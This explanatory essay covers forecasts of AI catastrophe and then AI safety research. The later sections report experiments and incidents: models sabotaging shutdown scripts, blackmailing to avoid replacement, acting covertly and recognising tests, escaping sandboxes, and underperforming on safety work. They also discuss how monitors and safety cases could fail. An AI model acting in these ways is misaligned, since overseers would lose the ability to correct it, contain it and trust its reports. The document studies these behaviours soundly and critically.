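AI Impacts, a research group focused on existential risk, ran a much larger but much briefer survey in 2023. Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at major AI conferences or in journals, about 15 percent of those they invited. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance to AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

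Other respondents got almost the same question, except that it named humans' inability to control AI as the cause. Their median was 10 percent. Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall. The extra words probably made respondents picture a particular scenario.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object that such surveys treat researchers as if they could see the future and hide how much they disagree. In the summer of 2024, this team at University College London emailed a survey to 99,516 authors of AI papers. It included the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team analysed 4,260 responses, of which 3,718 answered that question. Existential risk accounted for 3.4 percent of the answers, compared with 10.6 percent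 for malicious use and 8.8 percent for misinformation.

The figure is low partly because the researchers counted worries about aligning and controlling AI (4.0 percent) and about human disempowerment (1.0 percent) in separate categories. All three categories together total at most 8.4 percent, because a single answer could fall into more than one.

The question also doesn't measure probability. A researcher who thinks AI has a 5 percent chance of ending humanity may still worry most about misinformation, because she sees it every day. So the two surveys are compatible, and the 3.4 percent doesn't show that the other researchers think extinction is unlikely.

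*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This does not show how likely they thought a catastrophe was, since someone could hold that view because of a 1 percent risk or a 20 percent one.

### The Delphi study

The highest recent figures come from a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. The team, which included researchers at MIT, divided AI's dangers into 24 risks and defined five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. For each risk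 they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among the five levels according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years.

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by September 2030 if organisations carried on as usual. The highest probabilities were 21.5 percent for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21.0 percent for weapons and cyberattacks.

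Saeri and colleagues note that tournament forecasters had put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01 and 0.35 percent. The estimate for dangerous capabilities alone in their own Delphi study was 60 to 2,000 times higher. They attribute much of the gap to their lower bar for a catastrophe. The tournament required about 800 million deaths, while the Delphi study required one million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm to something like democracy. Saeri and colleagues had first set the financial bar at $10 billion, but raised it when a pilot test showed that some AI risks already cost more than that each year. The next level down still ended at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fell into neither level.

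The figures are also averages, while the tournament reported medians. If nine people say 1 percent and a tenth person says 50 percent, the median is 1 percent and the average is 5.9 percent. A probability can't go below zero, so very low answers pull an average down only a little, while a few very worried experts can raise it a lot.

One advantage of the short horizon and low bar is that people can check the forecasts in 2030. The experts put 18 risks at 10 percent or more and six others above 5 percent, which implies an expected total of at least two catastrophes among the 24 by then. Because the risks are linked, the likeliest results may be none or several. A loss of $100 billion is fairly easy to recognise, although people may dispute whether AI caused it. It would be much harder to agree on whether AI had done catastrophic damage to democratic norms.

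### How wording and sampling move the numbers

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, names framing effects, selection bias and anchoring (staying close to a number one has already seen) as weaknesses of expert surveys. All three affected the exercises above, and some of the effects were very large.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked members of the public about extinction in two ways. The median was 5 percent when people answered in percentages, and 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they answered in odds next to examples of very unlikely events. One of the institute's staff thought the tournament's participants were less susceptible to this effect, because most of the experts already had settled views and superforecasters are used to small probabilities. That seems right, but the wording could still have shifted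 their answers by a factor of ten without anyone noticing. The briefing on AI risk also listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5 percent.

Who takes part matters as well. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, about 42 percent of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, against 19 percent of the superforecasters, and the people who stay for months of argument about such threats may well be those who take them most seriously.

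The Delphi study has a similar problem. Where Saeri and colleagues could track invitations, 163 of 826 people (20 percent) took part. The experts also rated only the risks in their own areas, where they may be especially concerned. The University College London survey's published response rate of 7.6 percent includes everyone who started. Only 5.3 percent finished, and the 4,260 responses analyzed equal 4.3 percent of the people invited.

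When few experts answer a survey, the response rate alone doesn't show which way the results are biased. Researchers who think the subject is silly may ignore a survey about extinction, and so may those who are too busy building AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. A single survey can't show whether the arguments for concern persuade people who read them or whether only people who are already worried read them.

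When researchers survey the same people repeatedly, a change in the numbers can't come from a change in who answered. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs such a survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the panel's ninth wave, in which AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public estimated the chance that AI directly causes the death of more than 10 percent of the world's people. They also forecast smaller disasters and losses from cybercrime, and researchers should be able to score those forecasts much sooner.

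### How the tournament's short-range forecasts turned out

The 2022 tournament included some questions with answers that arrived within three years. In September 2025 the institute evaluated 38 of the 172 questions, and it summarised the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

Both groups badly underestimated progress in AI. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance, and the experts 8.6 percent. The other questions on AI progress were about scores on standard language model tests.

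| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If the olympiad were scored as a yes-or-no question, the experts' forecast would get a Brier score of 0.84 and the superforecasters' 0.95. Lower is better, and a forecast of 50 percent would get 0.25. Multiplying the probabilities in each column makes the four results about 65 times as likely on the experts' numbers as on the superforecasters'. That overstates the experts' advantage, because the same rapid advances in language models lay behind all four results, making them closer to one surprise than to four.

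Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, thought many of his colleagues had mistaken real progress for more of the hype that had disappointed people before. The forecasters stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Better information doesn't fully explain the experts' accuracy on AI, because they also expected too much from climate technology, where the superforecasters were closer. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Perhaps the experts expect fast change in whatever they study, which happened to be correct for AI.

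Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts did better than individuals, and perhaps slightly better than assuming no change, but it didn't beat extending the trend.

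### Whether being right about AI progress says anything about catastrophe

The institute compared each participant's accuracy on these questions with their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants were not clearly more or less worried than the rest.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Thirty-eight questions, many of them unrelated to AI, measure skill only roughly, and a rough measure tends to hide any link to skill. The participants most and least worried about AI also largely agreed on 45 shorter-range indicators, so the answers couldn't show which group was right about the century.

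Errors about AI progress matter more directly if a forecaster gave a low estimate because they expected slow progress. After the tournament, the organisers asked some participants how likely extinction by 2100 would be if artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined roughly as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, arrived by 2070. The median among 78 superforecasters was 1 percent, up from 0.225 percent without that assumption. Among a little over 20 experts, the median rose from 2 percent to 6 percent.

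By their own reasoning, superforecasters who have since concluded that AGI will come early should raise their estimates severalfold. Their estimates would still be only half of what the experts gave without assuming AGI. Even when both groups assume AGI, the experts' figure is six times as high. Most of the disagreement is about what powerful AI would do, and the olympiad medals AI systems have won give little evidence about that.

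More results will come in 2030. One question asks whether AGI will exist by then. The superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and the experts 9 percent. To avoid defining a test themselves, the organisers made the answer depend on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists. The outcome will be clear, but it will be one expert's opinion.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

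The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not use these numbers at all. They reason that a government must be able to justify its policies to the people those policies burden. If officials restrict AI because of a 10 percent risk, somebody has to explain where the 10 percent came from.

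Most risk estimates come from past cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Forecasters have suggested several reference classes for AI catastrophe, such as the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution. Narayanan and Kapoor think that none of them helps predict whether people will build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it.

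A good theory can make up for missing cases. No asteroid has ended a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Physicists can use data from nuclear tests to estimate how much dust would darken the sky and ruin harvests. Reactor engineers combine the failure rates of pumps and valves to estimate the chance of an accident. Nothing similar exists for AI, because the outcome depends on future inventions and on what governments and companies do.

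Some people have tried to build something like an event tree anyway. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones had happened:

**0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05**

Carlsmith's six steps include the claims that people can build powerful planning systems (65 percent), that they have strong reasons to use them (80 percent), and that safe systems are much harder to build than ones that merely look safe (40 percent). He multiplies the probabilities as a reactor study does, but he had no maintenance records for any step, so the six numbers are his own judgment. The result also depends on the number of steps. Someone who is unsure and assigns 50 percent to each step will get 1.6 percent with six steps and 0.1 percent with ten. Still, listing the steps lets a critic dispute a specific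 one, which isn't possible with only the final 5 percent.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the estimates are guesses because there are no cases or theory to base them on. They point to the spread among tournament participants, where the highest quarter of AI experts' estimates were at least 100 times the lowest quarter of superforecasters' estimates.

They also give reasons to think the guesses are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Under the logarithmic score, a common scoring rule, someone who gives a zero chance to an event that then happens gets an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to give a higher number. They say there may also be reasons for underestimates, but leave these aside because they think the burden of proof falls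 on people who want to restrict others' freedom.

### The forecaster who never goes below 1 percent

People often trust a forecaster who has been right before, even if the forecaster can't explain a particular number. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that a good record can't show that a forecaster's estimate of a very unlikely event is reliable.

Two forecasters, F and G, answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. F always gives the true probability. G does too, but never goes below 1 percent, so G gives 1 percent to an event with a one-in-a-million chance. How many forecasts would it take before F had a 95 percent chance of having the better record?

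The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Forecasters F and G score the same except on the one question in 100 whose true probability is below 1 percent. Suppose the true probability is 0.5 percent, and F gives 0.5 percent while G gives 1 percent. If the event doesn't happen, F scores better by about 0.005. If it does, F scores worse by 0.69, the logarithm of 2, because G gave it twice the probability. On average, F scores about 0.0015 better on such a question.

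Write ε for G's floor of 0.01. Averaged over every question, including the 99 in 100 on which they tie, F's gains from events that don't happen come to about ε²/2 and the losses from events that do happen come to ε²/4:

**average gap = ε²/2 − ε²/4 = ε²/4 = 0.000025**

The number of forecasts needed depends on how much luck there is in the comparison. For a 95 percent chance that the better forecaster is ahead, it is approximately

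**N = 1.645² × (variance of the difference in scores) ÷ (average gap)²**

Narayanan and Kapoor have two forecasters, F and G, answer different questions, so most of the difference between their scores comes from which questions each got and how those turned out. They estimate that it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to tell the forecasters apart by score with the logarithmic score, and a trillion with the Brier score. These rough figures leave out the constants. With the constants, the variance of the difference is 0.5, and the formula gives about two billion forecasts each for the logarithmic score.

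But an evaluator can give both forecasters the same questions, as tournaments do. They then get the same score on 99 questions in 100, and the luck on those questions cancels out. The variance of the difference falls from 0.5 to about 0.000025, which is also the average gap, so the formula reduces to 2.7 ÷ 0.000025, or about 110,000 forecasts. With the Brier score, the evaluator needs roughly 80,000.

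Only about 1,100 of those 110,000 questions concern events with a true probability below 1 percent, and five or six of those events will happen. The formula relies on a bell curve, which is inaccurate when so few of them happen, and an exact calculation gives about 137,000 questions. Both totals are more than 700 times smaller than a hundred million. An evaluator who asked only about events this rare would need just 1,100 to 1,400 questions.

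Larger errors can be detected with fewer forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1 percent chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose true chance is one in a million. Probably none will happen, and by the 3/*n* rule that is already good evidence that the forecaster's estimates were too high. So Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call systematic overestimates of such risks "simply empirically undetectable".

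The example does not affect their point about reference classes. A forecaster could have an excellent record on 1,100 rare events, such as coups, bank failures and dam collapses, and still be very bad at judging whether AI will cause extinction. They compare this to a successful election forecaster announcing that aliens will land within a year, a claim that a good record on elections gives no reason to believe.

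They also wrote that people who trust any of the tournament's figures should trust the superforecasters' over the AI experts', because forecasting specialists have usually done better than subject specialists. The tournament's later results weaken that advice, since the two groups were about equally accurate overall and the superforecasters did worse on AI.

### Hickman's reply

Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus and helped analyse the tournament while at the Forecasting Research Institute, defended the numbers in a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. She argued that everyone in the debate is already making forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, wrote that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. Leaving out the number only makes such a forecast vaguer, as with Sherman Kent's "serious possibility".

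Hickman also thinks that numbers help people discover why they disagree. She imagines a sceptic who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and a worried person who puts it at 10 percent. An AI-enabled cyberattack then shuts down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic had given such an attack a 1 percent chance, and now raises the estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand. The worried person had given it an 80 percent chance, and moves only from 10 to 10.2 percent.

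Her sceptic's numbers are inconsistent. Someone who gives the attack a 1 percent chance, and catastrophe a one in a thousand chance if the attack happens, must give catastrophe at least a one in 100,000 chance overall (0.01 × 0.001), which is ten times the sceptic's stated figure. The slip supports her argument, because nobody could have found it if the sceptic had just said "very unlikely". Checking for consistency doesn't require observing outcomes, but it can't show that a consistent forecaster is right.

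She agrees that AI catastrophe has no clear reference class, but says nuclear war has none either, and governments still have to decide how much to spend on preventing it. She thinks the estimates are useful mainly for spotting warning signs and tracking how opinion changes. Her example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The Metaculus community's forecast of an invasion rose from 34 percent in December 2021, when the question opened, to 45 percent in late January and 70 percent on 11 February. On 9 February, Al Jazeera published an article saying that Russia would not invade.

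That is a good case for forecasting wars, but the outcome was known within three months. Hickman says that people should also notice who is repeatedly wrong about AI in the short run, and distrust someone who keeps being surprised by its progress and still calls it hype. This is a reasonable test of claims about progress. The tournament's results give little support for extending it to catastrophe, because people's short-range accuracy had no visible connection with their estimates of its probability.

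The two sides are closer on policy than they seem. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that help across a range of possible risks and do no harm if the risk is negligible, and they reject restrictions on AI development. But if the estimates are too unreliable to show that the risk is 10 percent, they are also too unreliable to show that it is tiny, so a policy should also have to work if the risk is high. Whether a government should worry more about overestimating the risk or underestimating it is a question about values and the burden of proof, which a better forecast would not answer.

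### Effects that nobody will observe

The chance of a catastrophe also depends on what people do to prevent it. Saeri and colleagues asked their experts about two futures, and the average estimate for dangerous capabilities was 21.5 percent under business as usual and 12 percent if companies and governments took pragmatic precautions. The difference is an estimate of how much the precautions would achieve. At most one of these futures will happen, so people can compare at most one of the figures with the outcome and can never observe the difference.

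An estimate of what a delay achieves would have the same problem. For example, an AI company might put off training its next model by six weeks to make it safer, and forecasters might expect this to postpone dangerous AI capabilities by 2 to 3 days.

An effect that small would be plausible if the company continued its other research and its competitors did not stop. Critics could examine each assumption in the forecasters' model, as they can examine CBO's multipliers.

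Nobody could check the estimated effect of the delay. Suppose that, after the delay, an AI first passed an agreed test of dangerous capability on 1 March 2028. Without the delay it might have passed on 27 February, in mid-January or on the same day, and there would be no way to know which. Repeating the experiment would not help much, because forecasts of when AI will reach a given ability are often wrong by years, and the estimated effect is less than a week.

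## AI safety experts: how they are recognised and what their tests show

People who estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe can offer only their own reasoning. AI safety researchers also run experiments to find out whether an AI system might deceive its users, help somebody build a weapon or escape its operators' control, and how to prevent this. Much of the work concerns alignment, or getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend.

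Some judgments by AI safety experts are easy to check. If a researcher reports that a filter blocks 99 percent of a set of dangerous requests, anyone who has the filter and the requests can repeat the count. But companies and governments most need to know whether a system will cause a disaster once millions of people use it, or whether a more capable successor will. A safe system would go a year without a disaster, but so might a dangerous one that has not yet met the conditions that would trigger one. If a company decides not to release a system, nobody learns what the system would have done.

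The system may also behave differently during a test. The Cold Takes essay *AI safety seems hard to measure* calls this the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who hid his doping. From the outside, it is hard to tell whether an AI behaves well or only appears to.

### Who counts as an expert

No licence or degree makes someone an AI safety expert. Colleagues, funders and employers decide, and Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jazwinska and colleagues studied how they do it in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They describe an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. Its ideas come from effective altruism, from the study of existential risk and from longtermism, the view that people should give great weight to the distant future. Ahmed and colleagues examine four places where the community forms and passes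 on its knowledge:

- Web forums and career advice. People post research without peer review and others build on it within days, while the careers organisation 80,000 Hours directs newcomers to jobs.
- AI forecasting, which produces the dates and probabilities that make the work seem urgent.
- Research papers on AI safety.
- Prize competitions, which pay for good answers to questions that the organisers choose.

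A student might read a few well-known books, join a campus group, post on a forum, win a place on a training programme and then get a job at an AI company. At each step, people already in the field judge the newcomer.

In Overthink's podcast interview *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed explained that the study began in 2022, when her team looked at who had received grants from the FTX Future Fund, the charity of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, and at the jobs that 80,000 Hours recommended. The fund soon collapsed along with his business. In another interview, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), she recalls asking her co-authors whether the study would still matter if the whole community had dissolved within a year, but the community grew instead.

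A study that starts from one donor's grants will tend to find people whom that donor connects. Ahmed and colleagues also chose not to examine other communities in depth, so they cannot show how unusual this one is. Physicists, for example, also learn from senior colleagues which problems matter. The editors of the journal issue that included the study told Hendrix that its contributors had reviewed one another's papers, a practice close to the insularity the study criticises. Ahmed says that most of the people she interviewed were very earnest, and that not all of them identified as effective altruists.

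Later reporting supports much of her description. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, joining the Alignment Forum, a selective website for alignment research, requires "significant trust" from existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs beginners with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. Coefficient Giving, a funder with roots in effective altruism, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the arrival of powerful AI. It is also Transformer's main funder, which gave Transformer some reason to report more gently.

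The same people also move between roles. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, then founded a research centre from which METR, a non-profit that tests leading models, later split off. Transformer reports that he then became head of safety at the American government's AI standards centre. He may well be the best person for each job, but if the company, the outside tester and the government all draw on one small group, their agreement provides less independent evidence than it seems to.

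People who study present harms from AI, such as wrongful arrests caused by face recognition, mostly belong to a separate group called AI ethics. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) maps more than 6,000 papers and finds that safety and ethics researchers mainly work within their own groups. One expert interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) complained that even at shared conferences "the safety groups have money and presence". Who counts as an AI risk expert therefore depends partly on which risks a funder has in mind.

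### What members reply

AI safety researchers don't deny most of this, and their main defence is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that "three months at the frontier is like three years" elsewhere. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, said that hiring someone he already knows saves him the work of vetting a stranger.

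AI safety researchers also doubt that they miss much by skipping peer review. Computer scientists review papers unpaid and under pressure, and so many now have chatbots do it that a major conference has condemned the practice. The Alignment Forum's founders expected online discussion to be a faster and more thorough form of peer review. Sometimes it is, and a post that interests the right people can get detailed criticism in days.

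But popular posts get most of that attention. *An alignment journal features and policies*, written by researchers who are setting up a peer-reviewed *Alignment Journal*, describes forum feedback as very uneven and often lacking deep expert review. The speed argument explains why people skip review, and would justify skipping it if review were a formality, but it gives no reason to think that unreviewed work is right.

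Outsiders and members also disagree about how open the forums are. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an academic who works on AI safety, publicly criticised the forum LessWrong for five days running, and the site's administrator, Oliver Habryka, argued back. *Arguing about LessWrong's engagement with external academic* reconstructs the dispute, which was partly about how the site had treated one of Hadfield-Menell's papers.

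### A space between fields

Anna Thieser, Jack LaViolette and Gil Eyal see the same mixture of people as a strength. Their 2026 conference paper, *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, places AI safety between universities, companies, non-profits and governments. They call it a "trading zone", where people with different aims can cooperate without first agreeing on what they are doing. In their map of co-authorship, people with both academic and company credentials connect universities with companies.

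Thieser and colleagues also read job advertisements. Stanford PACS's *Technology, Culture, and Power Speaker Series* (2025), the notice for an earlier talk on the project, gives the number as 168, all from the 80,000 Hours website. The advertisements ask for both academic rigour and industrial innovation, and for independent thinkers who work well in teams. The work has similar tensions, because people who are supposed to reduce AI's risks often help to advance AI, and some of their methods could be dangerous. Thieser and colleagues argue that these ambiguities keep the parties together and don't show that the field is immature or dishonest.

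This account of how the field holds together seems right. If a researcher finds a way to stop a chatbot from explaining how to make a poison, a professor can publish it, a company can sell a safer product and a government can reassure voters, all without agreeing on a definition of safety. But Ahmed remarked that with such a loose definition it is "very hard to point to specific wins". It is also impossible to show that a goal that vague has been missed, as with the "fair chance" in the Bay of Pigs review. The sample of advertisements came from one of the places Ahmed had studied, so it probably represents that route into the field better than university or government hiring.

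### Journals, institutes and an international report

Some AI safety work has moved into institutions that outsiders recognise. The *Alignment Journal* will have an ombudsman to hear complaints against its editors, according to *The alignment journal organization personnel and scope*. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) reviews the peer-reviewed research and warns that this approach leaves out much of the work on forums and in preprints.

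Governments have set up their own AI safety institutes. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes how the first ones partnered with companies, including the American institute's August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on research and testing. Britain's institute, UK AISI, has awarded grants to 60 alignment projects and raised the total funding to £27 million. The institutes give AI safety researchers an official position, though they have to recruit from the same small pool of researchers.

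The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is the nearest thing to a collective verdict. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. It summarises the evidence and leaves policy to governments. The report found that developers now have more difficulty testing systems reliably before release, because models more often distinguish a test from real use. This finding undermines much of the evidence the report had to work with. Such a broad panel makes it less likely that one group's views will pass for consensus, but it can't make up for the lack of observed outcomes.

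Moving into journals also doesn't guarantee that anyone repeats the work. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, coded ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim. With only ten papers, the true share that cite such a check could still be as high as 28 percent. Navaie coded the papers alone, and the result supports a code of conduct he is proposing. His measure is also harsh, because a new paper can't cite a replication that nobody has had time to do. Independent checks do happen later, and one greatly changed the interpretation of a famous experiment on shutting down AI systems.

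### Four ways to make a future danger visible

No AI system has yet taken over a company or a country, so researchers who worry about this can't study it directly. Thieser and colleagues examined a set of safety experiments and found four ways they make a speculative danger tangible: behavioural signatures, microcosms, existence proofs and stress tests. Each has a well-known example from 2025, though one experiment can work in several of these ways.

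A behavioural signature is an observable behaviour that researchers take as a sign of a tendency they can't observe. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit, gave AI models a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down when the model asked for the next problem. The model could edit the shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100 runs.

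The worrying interpretation is that a system that blocks a shutdown script today might one day stop people from switching it off when it matters. That requires the sabotage to come from something like a drive to keep running. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tested another explanation, that the model had two conflicting instructions and gave priority to finishing the problems. When they rewrote the prompt to say clearly that the shutdown came first, the sabotage disappeared in Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and in o3. Schlatter and colleagues then tried more prompts and newer models, and in one case found sabotage in 97 percent of runs. Some of the sabotage went against explicit instructions, so confusion doesn't explain all of it. But the large effect of wording shows that the count of 79 in 100 depended on the prompt as well as the model.

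The publication Transformer describes a paper that compares AI safety tests to the ape-language research of 50 years ago, when scientists who hoped that chimpanzees could use language saw it in ambiguous gestures. Researchers who expect AI to be dangerous face the same temptation to see what they expect in ambiguous behaviour.

A microcosm is a small artificial setting that contains the feared situation. In a study for Anthropic called *Agentic Misalignment*, Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave 16 AI models from several developers the role of email assistant at an invented company. From the emails, a model could learn that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96 percent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 percent.

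The scenario is useful because it includes a goal, a threat to that goal, and the means to respond, which are the parts that matter according to the theory. It is also contrived. The researchers put the affair and the deadline among a handful of emails and ruled out the gentler options, as they acknowledged, and they knew of no such case in real use. A real assistant would read thousands of dull messages and might never face such a choice, so the 96 percent figure cannot be used to estimate how often blackmail would happen.

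In one version, the researchers had Claude consider whether the situation was real. It made the threat in 55 percent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those where it concluded that it was a test. Tests may therefore understate the danger, because models may behave better when they recognise a test. Alternatively, what the model said it believed may not reliably indicate why it made the threat.

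An existence proof shows that something can happen by producing one case of it. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues took GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and trained it further on 6,000 examples that contained only computer code with hidden security flaws. The retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 percent of a chosen set of ordinary questions, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the training examples used the same flawed code but had the user ask for it for a security class.

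This is the strongest of the four experiments because its claim is modest. Before it, a developer could have believed that narrow bad training produces only narrow bad behaviour, and one clear case is enough to refute that. The control with the security class also shows that the apparent intention behind the code mattered. The work passed ordinary peer review and appeared in *Nature* in January 2026. One case does not show how common the effect is, and on a broader set of questions that the team had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 percent. No developer would train a model on flawed code on purpose, so the experiment's relevance depends on how often similar material gets into real training data by accident.

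OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models so that, before doing a task, they read and reason about a set of rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking instructions or hiding information. Bronson Schoen and colleagues then stress-tested the models in more than 180 situations unlike those in the training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent in o3, and from 8.7 percent to 0.3 percent in a smaller model.

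A thirtyfold fall in covert actions is a good result, and testing on unfamiliar situations makes it more convincing. But the researchers also found that the trained models more often wrote, in the reasoning they produce before answering, that they were probably being tested. When the researchers removed these remarks from the reasoning, covert actions became more common. Some of the improvement therefore came from recognising the test, which won't help when there is no test. It is also hard to estimate from the remaining 0.4 percent how often covert actions would happen in ordinary use. If a million ordinary tasks a day were like the test situations, there would be 4,000 covert actions a day. Ordinary tasks give far less occasion for them, but nobody knows how much less.

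The shutdown, blackmail and covert-action experiments test models in arranged situations, and their results have to be extended to more capable models in situations that nobody arranged. More runs make the measured rate more precise but don't make that inference any more reliable. An incident at OpenAI came closer to an observed outcome. The company's policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal cybersecurity tests in which its models, running with reduced safeguards, got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at another company, which nobody had instructed them to target. Like a stuck valve that doesn't lead to a meltdown, this showed that one part of the feared sequence can happen.

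### The safety case

Developers increasingly want to combine such evidence into a safety case, which states the claim that a system is safe, the smaller claims this depends on, and the evidence for each. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing certain kinds of advanced training. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors would be hard.

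OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes three stages. Researchers contain a new model in isolated computer systems, called sandboxes, while they develop it. Staff may then use it under close monitoring, and finally the company releases it to the public. A review has to approve each move. A much simplified safety case for staff use might look like this:

- **Main claim: staff can use the model without a serious risk of large-scale harm.**
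  - Claim A: the model rarely acts against its instructions.
    - Evidence: alignment tests, including stress tests.
  - Claim B: if it did, monitoring would detect it.
    - Evidence: testers plant harmful actions and count how many the monitors flag.
  - Claim C: staff could then stop it.
    - Evidence: OpenAI reports that a central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.
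  - Claim D: it could do little damage before then.
    - Evidence: attempts to break out of the sandbox fail.

The main claim still holds if A is false, as long as B, C and D are true. This structure is attractive because A is the hardest claim to establish. C is the easiest, because someone can time the halt with a stopwatch.

Suppose testers plant 1,000 harmful actions and the monitors flag every one. By the 3/*n* rule, the monitors probably miss fewer than 0.3 percent of actions like these. But testers can plant only the harmful actions they think of, and a very capable model might take one they hadn't thought of.

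The layers can also fail together, as a reactor's two emergency pumps can. Suppose the monitors miss 5 percent of harmful actions and the sandbox fails to contain 10 percent. If the failures are independent, 0.5 percent of harmful actions get past both. If 4 percent of harmful actions exploit a flaw in software that both layers share, about eight times as many get past both. Testing each layer separately would not reveal the difference, because each layer's failure rate is the same in both cases.

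The earlier breakout is evidence against Claim D. OpenAI can reply that it has since repaired the controls and that its strongest models now probe the sandbox continually. The evidence from this probing depends on how hard the models try. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, which matters because AI models now produce part of the evidence for safety.

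A reader should therefore ask what result would have made the company abandon each claim. An undetected planted action would count against B, and a breakout would count against D. A is harder to test because a clean result could come from a well-behaved model or from one that recognised the tests. A company could look for evidence of that recognition in what the model writes, as Schoen and colleagues did, but it would find none if the model recognised a test without writing about it.

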